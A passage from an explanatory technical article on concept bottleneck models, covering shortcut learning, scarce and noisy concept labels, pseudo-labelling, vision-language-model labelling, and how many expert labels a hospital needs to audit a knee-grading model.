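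However, a team could easily overlook such errors. With a biased encoder, every method except the bottleneck did about equally well on images that had the usual noise. Their differences appeared only on clean images, and a team that didn't suspect the noise would have no reason to collect those.

### The case for using a causal graph anyway

Supporters of causal structure can accept all this and still argue that a graph is worth having. Their best evidence is the improvement on the coloured digits after the researchers supplied the true digit. C²BM, which had no connection between colour and parity, improved the most. The other models had kept that connection, so supplying the true digit could not fully correct them. Bortolotti and colleagues' test also supports this argument. With full concept labels and an unrestricted head, the F1 score on new pairs was only 0.40, so improving the encoder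 isn't enough if the head is free to learn a rule that happens to fit.

The graph also spreads a correction to the variables that depend on the corrected concept, and to no others. This benefit depends on the arrows being right, as the example with age shows, and on an expert being available to make the correction.

Finally, a graph makes some violations easier to find because it rules out specific effects. If the graph has no path from the scanner to the grade except through the listed findings, then changing the scanner while holding the finding scores fixed should leave the grade unchanged. A hospital that has scanned the same knees on both machines can test this. It can also compare the weights for the two scanners. In the invented example, anyone who listed the weights would see that the weight on "bone spur" changes sign with the scanner. The negative weight on lung cancer is equally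 easy to spot. The weights in a standard network don't have such clear meanings.

Errors inside the encoder are harder to see. If the model classifies a green 4 as a 9, the arrow from digit to parity still works correctly, and the weights may look normal. The mistake looks like any other misclassified digit until someone compares the predicted digits with the true ones on images that include green even numbers.

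## Working with few or unreliable concept labels

Checking predicted digits is easy when every image is labeled with its digit. But a hospital would have to pay a radiologist to record the findings in each knee, so it may have severity grades for 10,000 images and concept labels for only 100. Task accuracy can't replace the missing labels. In the experiment with swapped encoders and heads, models trained with weak concept supervision did their task almost perfectly but got about half the concept values wrong.

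### Four kinds of scarcity

Concept labels can be scarce in four ways, and each disables different checks.

| What is scarce | Example | What becomes unreliable or impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | A radiologist has labelled 100 of 10,000 knees | Estimating how often concept scores are wrong in a small group of images |
| Labelled concepts per image | Each knee has labels for one or two of ten findings | Testing the graph's independences, measuring leakage between concepts, inserting all the true values |
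| Positives for a rare concept | A finding occurs in 2% of knees | Using concept accuracy to judge whether the encoder recognises the finding |
| Labels for the spurious concept | Nobody recorded the scanner | Computing worst-group accuracy, testing whether the scanner affects the scores |

Suppose a hospital labels each of ten findings in a separate random tenth of its 10,000 images. Each finding then has 1,000 labels, but only about 100 images have labels for both findings in any pair, and about 10 have labels for all of any three. If the hospital instead labelled all ten findings in the same 1,000 images, the total number of labels would be the same, but every pair would be labelled together in 1,000 images.

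Missing concept labels are less of a problem for training. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) train an encoder on partial labels by averaging the concept error only over the image-concept pairs that have a label.

When a finding is rare, an encoder can have high accuracy without detecting it. If 2% of knees have the finding, 100 labelled knees contain about two positives, and an encoder that never reports the finding is right 98% of the time. AUC is a better measure. It is the chance that the encoder gives a higher score to a random image with the finding than to one without it, so guessing gives 50%. In *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report both measures for a skin disease model trained with 1%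 of the concept labels. Its concept accuracy was 86.1%, but its AUC was 50.5%.

Checking whether the encoder's mistakes cluster on one scanner requires a record of which scanner produced at least some of the images, however many bone spur labels there are. The searches for unnamed shortcuts may suggest the scanner as a candidate, but they don't remove the need for this record.

### How many labels an audit needs

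A *bias-conflicting example* is one on which the spurious feature points to the wrong label, such as a waterbird on land or a severely arthritic knee on the fixed scanner. A model that relies on the shortcut makes most of its mistakes on these examples, so an audit needs enough of them. If 5% of the 10,000 knees are bias-conflicting and the hospital labels a random 1%, it can expect about 5 bias-conflicting images among the 100 it labels. About 12% of such samples will contain two or fewer.

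Suppose the encoder's bone spur score is right for all five. If its true error rate on conflicts is u, the chance of seeing no errors in n of them is (1 − u)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of u at which this chance falls to 5%:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 5, the bound is 45%, so an encoder that gets all five conflicts right could still be wrong on nearly half of all conflicts. To bring the bound down to 5%, the hospital needs 59 conflicts without an error. Only one random image in 20 is a conflict, so the hospital would have to label about 1,180 images on average to find 59 conflicts, or about 1,450 to be 95% sure of finding them. One mistake among the 59 would raise the bound to 7.8%.

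Targeted labelling needs far fewer concept labels. The hospital already has a severity grade for every knee. If the image files also record the scanner, the hospital can list all 500 conflicts without any concept labels and send a random 59 to the radiologist.

If the files don't record the scanner, a rough detector can narrow the search. A detector that flags 80% of the conflicts and 5% of the other images would flag 400 conflicts and 475 others. About 46% of the flagged images would then be conflicts, so labelling about 130 flagged images would yield about 59 conflicts. The resulting bound of 5% applies only to conflicts that the detector can find. If the encoder were wrong on every conflict the detector missed, its error rate over all conflicts could be as high as 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%.

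The choice of images also must not depend on the scores under test. Picking images that the model misclassified would reveal conflicts quickly but exaggerate the error rate.

Targeting which images to label also helps with rare concepts. For each concept, De Santis and colleagues select up to 1,000 images, half of which activate a related feature in the network, and spread both halves across the classes. If a concept occurs in 1% of images, 1,000 random images would include about ten positives, while this selection can include several hundred. However, the selection favours the strongest activations, so it may miss faint examples. The balanced sample also doesn't show how common the concept is.

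### What labelling errors do to a comparison

These calculations assume that the labels are correct. Suppose instead that a labeller records 80% of the bone spurs that exist (a *sensitivity* of 0.8) and correctly records their absence in 90% of the other knees (a *specificity* of 0.9). If the true frequency of bone spurs is p, the frequency in the labels is

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p.

If bone spurs occur in 70% of severe knees and 30% of mild ones, a labeller with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity will report them in about 59% and 31%, which shrinks the difference from 0.40 to 0.28. As long as the labeller has the same error rates in both classes, the true difference is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here. Anyone who knows the two error rates can divide by this factor to recover the true difference, but measuring it with the same precision takes about 2.2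 times as many labels in this example as it would with error-free ones.

Errors that depend on the class are worse, because they can create a difference where none exists. A radiologist who has seen the severity grade may look harder for bone spurs in severe knees. Suppose the radiologist's sensitivity and specificity are 0.9 and 0.8 in severe knees, and 0.7 and 0.95 in mild ones. If half the knees in each class have a bone spur, the labels show spurs in 55% of severe knees and 37.5% of mild ones. Collecting more labels only makes this false difference of 17.5 points look more certain. Labels from someone who used scanner traces as a clue would have the same problem.

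Such errors can also hide leakage. The usual measures test whether a score contains information beyond the concept label, so they find none when the score copies a label that itself partly encodes the class. De Santis and colleagues attribute leakage in an earlier model, VLG-CBM, to labelling that depends on the image's class. For example, if a labeller looks for webbed feet only in pictures of waterbirds, every landbird gets the label "absent", and the "webbed feet" label partly indicates "waterbird".

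### Which concepts suffer most from random errors

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the harm from wrong labels in the CUB bird and AwA2 animal datasets. They randomly flipped concept labels in the training data and changed class labels at the same rate. Wrong concept labels alone did almost as much harm as both kinds of error together.

| Share of labels changed | Concept accuracy, CUB | Task accuracy, CUB | Task accuracy with every concept corrected, CUB | Task accuracy, AwA2 |
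|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |

At 40% noise, concept accuracy dropped moderately, but the model became almost useless for naming birds, so an auditor who checked only concept accuracy would underestimate the damage. Correcting every concept didn't repair the model, because the head had also learned from bad labels. For the Le Conte's sparrow, "grey back" lost most of its weight and irrelevant concepts gained some. The head's weights are therefore a poor guide to which concepts matter when the labels are this noisy.

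The damage was concentrated in the roughly 23% of concepts that lost more accuracy than average, which Park and colleagues call *susceptible*. At 40% noise, the encoder got 39.6% of these concepts' values right, compared with 98.6% for the others. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all susceptible. Park and colleagues suspect that susceptible concepts have more ambiguous meanings, and that noise makes rare but informative concepts harder to learn.

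A simpler explanation would also fit the figures. Only about 20% of the concept labels in CUB are "present". If a concept occurs in 20% of images and 40% of its labels are flipped, it is marked present in 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 80% = 44% of the noisy labels, still under half. An encoder that can't learn to recognize the concept therefore does best by always predicting "absent". It will then be right about the many features a bird lacks and wrong about the few it has, which are the ones that identify the species. Park and colleagues illustrate susceptibility with the concepts of a single species, so the susceptible concepts may largely be those the species has. Reporting accuracy separately for present and absent concepts would show whether this is so.

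Their first remedy is sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose error stays low when the weights change slightly. It raised task accuracy on CUB by 3.9 points at 20% noise, 1.0 at 40%, and 4.7 with clean labels, so it seems to improve training in general more than it counteracts noise. They also propose correcting the concepts the model is least certain about.

Park and colleagues flipped each label independently, whatever the class. Their results therefore don't show what happens when the errors follow a shortcut.

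### Copying labels from similar images

A *semi-supervised* method trains on images both with and without concept labels. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) applied this idea to bottlenecks by training on *pseudo-labels*, which a program computes for the unlabelled images. In the version by Yang and colleagues, the program averages the labels of the labelled images with the most similar features, weighting each label by one over its image's distance. If the three nearest knees are at distances 1, 2 and 4, and only the first two have a bone spur, the pseudo-label for bone spur is (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 0.86.

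Yang and colleagues argue that the 2024 method finds neighbours with features learned from everyday photographs, which are poorly suited to medical images. Their model, HyperCBM, updates the features as it trains on medical images. It also links groups of related concepts so that evidence for one can inform the others. They tested it on ultrasound scans of placentas and breasts and on photographs of skin disease. The table gives concept AUC for different shares of labelled training images.

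| Dataset | Ordinary bottleneck, 10% | 2024 method, 10% | HyperCBM, 1% | HyperCBM, 10% | HyperCBM, 40% | HyperCBM, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placenta (671 scans) | 57.6% | 56.3% | 52.7% | 64.4% | 68.2% | 71.5% |
| Breast (254 scans) | 52.7% | 52.9% | 53.8% | 56.7% | 61.9% | 64.1% |
| Skin (3,205 photographs) | 50.5% | 53.1% | 50.5% | 54.6% | 60.1% | 62.3% |

HyperCBM makes better use of 10% of the labels than the other two methods, but its scores on breast and skin images are still close to chance. The results at 1% are less surprising because, after the split into training and test data, 1% is about five placenta scans and about two breast scans.

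With 40% of the labels, HyperCBM graded placentas about as accurately as a standard network with no concept layer (78.8% against 78.2%). When Yang and colleagues set all concept scores above 0.1 to zero, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 56.4%, so the head does use the scores. But the concept AUC was 68%, which means many of the scores are poor measures of the findings they are named after.

Yang and colleagues warn that pseudo-labels may be noisy when the unlabelled images come from a different setting. A shortcut could also make pseudo-labels less reliable within one hospital. If two knee images have similar features because they came from the same mobile scanner, one patient's bone spur label could be copied to the other. This would strengthen the correlation between scanner and bone spurs in the training labels. None of the three datasets has a planted shortcut to test this.

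### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model, trained on images and text, can label concepts without an expert. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compared labels from three such models with the datasets' own labels. CLIP measures how well an image matches a phrase, Grounding DINO locates objects described in words, and LLaVA answers questions about an image. Each cell gives average precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the true values it finds).

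| Labelling model | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Label quality varies so much between datasets that good results on bird images are little guide to results on knee images. The models did badly on Shapes3D, although its concepts are plain shapes and colours. According to the study, this may be because the artificial scenes look unlike the models' training images. Larger models would probably label better, according to the same study, and all three models it used are now old or small by current standards.

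Task performance didn't reveal the poor labels. On CelebA, every bottleneck trained on model-made labels predicted gender with an F1 score of at least 0.95. But leakage, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.99 with labels from LLaVA and 0.92 for a bottleneck using Grounding DINO, compared with 0.41 with human labels. On CUB, however, leakage was lower with model-made labels (at most 0.02) than with human ones (0.10).

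The labelling model may also have learned the shortcut, a risk the study raises but doesn't test. If a labelling model marks "webbed feet" on every bird over water, an encoder trained on its labels will learn to do the same. An audit that used more labels from that model would find no errors, even on 59 bias-conflicting images, because the encoder and the labelling model would make the same mistakes. A better labelling model is less likely to have learned the shortcut, but its average accuracy can't show whether it has, because bias-conflicting images are too rare to affect the average much.

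De Santis and colleagues use a newer model, GPT-4.1. They show it 25 images in a grid, together with 25 images that strongly activate the relevant network feature, and ask which of the first 25 contain the concept. Labelling images in grids is much cheaper than labelling them one at a time, but slightly less accurate. GPT-4.1 labels both the training and test images, so agreement between the encoder and the labels can't expose a mistake that GPT-4.1 makes consistently.

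Using a language model to correct concept scores has given mixed results. In one setting of *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark with artificial robots, a bottleneck was 84.5% accurate without corrections. When every uncertain concept was corrected, accuracy rose to 92.0% with perfect answers and 86.0% with an expert's, but fell to 83.6% with a language model's. In another setting, a language model's corrections raised accuracy from 77.6% to 80.3%. In the first setting, accuracy with the expert's answers was highest, at 88.6%, when they replaced at most one concept per robot.

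### Combining a few expert labels with a pretrained model

*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) presents VH-CBM (for "vision plus human"), which gets its concept labels from experts. It takes from the vision-language model only an *embedding* of each image, a list of numbers that serves as the model's internal description. Images with similar embeddings tend to have similar content, even when the model answers questions about them badly.

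For each concept, a *Gaussian process* spreads the experts' labels to other images. This is a statistical method that assumes similar inputs have similar values, and that reports its uncertainty. For embeddings z and z′, the similarity is proportional to

exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²),

where ρ sets how quickly it fades. If ρ = 1, the factor is 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 3. An image far from every labelled one therefore gets little information from them, and its concept prediction stays uncertain. A linear head then learns to predict the label from the concept scores of all the training images.

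Debole and colleagues started with 40 labelled images and added 60 at a time until they had 340. The table gives F1 scores for the concepts. "Best model-made" is the best of three bottlenecks whose labels came only from vision-language models. The two VH-CBM figures are for embeddings from CLIP and from DINO, a model trained on images alone.

| Dataset | Share labelled | Bottleneck, all labels | Bottleneck, 340 images | Best model-made | VH-CBM, 340 images |
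|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.71% | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.65 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.67 / 0.66 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.82 / 0.89 |

VH-CBM beats model-made labels on every dataset. Debole and colleagues report better concepts with as little as 1% of the data annotated, which matches the first two rows. The other two datasets are smaller, so 340 images are a larger share of the data. In the skin lesion dataset, the "concepts" are seven types of lesion and the task is to tell malignant from benign, so that test resembles ordinary classification.

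Much of the improvement may come from the embeddings. A linear classifier trained on the DINO embeddings with the same number of labelled images did about as well as VH-CBM on CelebA and skin lesions. The Gaussian process has a clearer advantage in *calibration*, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. VH-CBM's calibration error was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.31 to 0.40 for an ordinary bottleneck with the same number of labelled images.

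Good calibration helps with *active learning*, in which the model selects what the expert labels next. VH-CBM selects the concepts whose predictions are least certain, within images chosen at random. Debole and colleagues found that this improved concept predictions faster than random labelling, though VH-CBM also beat the alternatives without active learning.

Active learning is less suitable for finding shortcuts. An encoder that relies on the mobile scanner to detect bone spurs may be wrong with high confidence about a spur in an image from the fixed scanner. If it gives that spur a probability of 2%, its uncertainty is 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for a probability of 50%, so the expert would see the more uncertain images first and perhaps never see this one. VH-CBM has a further weakness if the embeddings reflect the scanner or the background, because it would then spread labels between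 images that share these features. Debole and colleagues don't test this, but they suggest asking experts to label out-of-distribution images to reduce entanglement and leakage.

### When a small number of labels is provably enough

The number of labels a concept needs depends on what the encoder has already learned without them. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) considers the favourable case where the encoder has already separated the causes of the image into individual variables, one per concept. These variables are unnamed, and their scales may differ from those the experts use. Labels are needed only to match each variable with its concept and to learn how to convert between the scales. For a similar reason, a single label was enough in the XOR example once the encoder read each bit separately.

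Their linear method predicts each concept from all the variables, with a penalty that encourages it to use only one. With probability at least 1 − δ, it matches every concept correctly if the number of labelled examples is at least

n = 64c²σ² (p + √(8p ln(d/δ)) + 8 ln(d/δ)) / E².

Here d is the number of concepts, p is the number of terms used to convert each variable, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the labels. E is the permitted error in the estimated weights, which can be at most half the size of the true weight. The constant c depends on how strongly the variables are correlated.

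If p = 1, σ = 0.1, E = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and correlations are at most 1/70, then c ≈ 1.86. With these values, the formula requires about 440 labelled examples for ten concepts and about 615 for 100. The increase is only about 40% because the number of concepts, d, appears only inside a logarithm.

The guarantee depends on strict assumptions. It requires correlations below 1/14, or about 0.07, while the planted correlation between sex and edema in the chest X-rays was 0.65. It also assumes normally distributed noise, which doesn't fit yes-or-no labels. Fokkema and colleagues have a more flexible method, but they prove only that its matching becomes correct as the number of labels grows without limit.

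The assumption about the encoder matters most for shortcuts. It implies that bone spurs and scanner traces are already in separate variables, so the theorem doesn't cover an encoder that mixes them. To show how much the results depend on this assumption, the table gives the share of variables that the linear method matched wrongly in experiments with three encoders trained without concept labels.

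| Encoder and data | 10 labels | 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | R², 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE, simulated time series | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.77 |
| iVAE, simulated time series | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0.28 |
| CITRIS-VAE, rendered 3D scenes | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0.44 |
| iVAE, rendered 3D scenes | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0.48 |

On the same simulated data, 20 labels were enough for one encoder, while 1,000 still left a few errors for another. The last column shows how much of the variation in a concept its variable explains, where 1 is perfect. A correct match can still give a poor concept score, even with 10,000 labels. Fokkema and colleagues found that the method often worked when correlations were stronger than the theorem allows.

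### Dividing a fixed label budget

A team with a fixed number of labels should use them for the audit first and train on what is left, because the first few dozen audit labels are unusually valuable. If the audit finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate falls from 100% to 45% after checking 5 conflicts, 14% after 20 and 5% after 59. Reaching 1% takes 299, so going beyond 59 is seldom worthwhile unless mistakes have very serious consequences. In comparison, raising the labelled share of the placenta scans from 10% to 20%, about 47 more images, increased HyperCBM's concept AUC from 64.4% to 67.1%.

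For a hospital that can afford 500 labelled knees and knows which scanner produced each image, the rule works out as follows:

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate e on bias-conflicting images. An audit without errors needs about 3/e images, or 59 for a rate of 5%.
2. Draw that many at random from each conflicting group, here severe knees on the fixed scanner and mild knees on the mobile one. This uses 118 images, which must stay out of training.
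3. Use the other 382 for training. Include both scanners at every grade, and let active learning choose some of the labels.
4. If the audit finds a serious problem, add its images to the training data and draw new ones to test the repaired model.

One set of audit images is enough for all ten findings if the radiologist labels every finding on each image. For all ten bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, each group needs 104 images instead of 59.

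Audit labels also have to be more accurate than training labels. With a specificity of 0.9, the labels for 59 knees without bone spurs would almost certainly include a false positive, so even a perfect encoder would appear to make mistakes. Two radiologists should therefore read every audit image without seeing the severity grade or the model's scores. Pseudo-labels and labels from vision-language models can supplement the training data, but they shouldn't replace the radiologists' labels in the audit.

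If the hospital can label only 100 images, it can use 20 from each conflicting group for the audit, train on the other 60 with a pretrained embedding, and report a bound of 14%.
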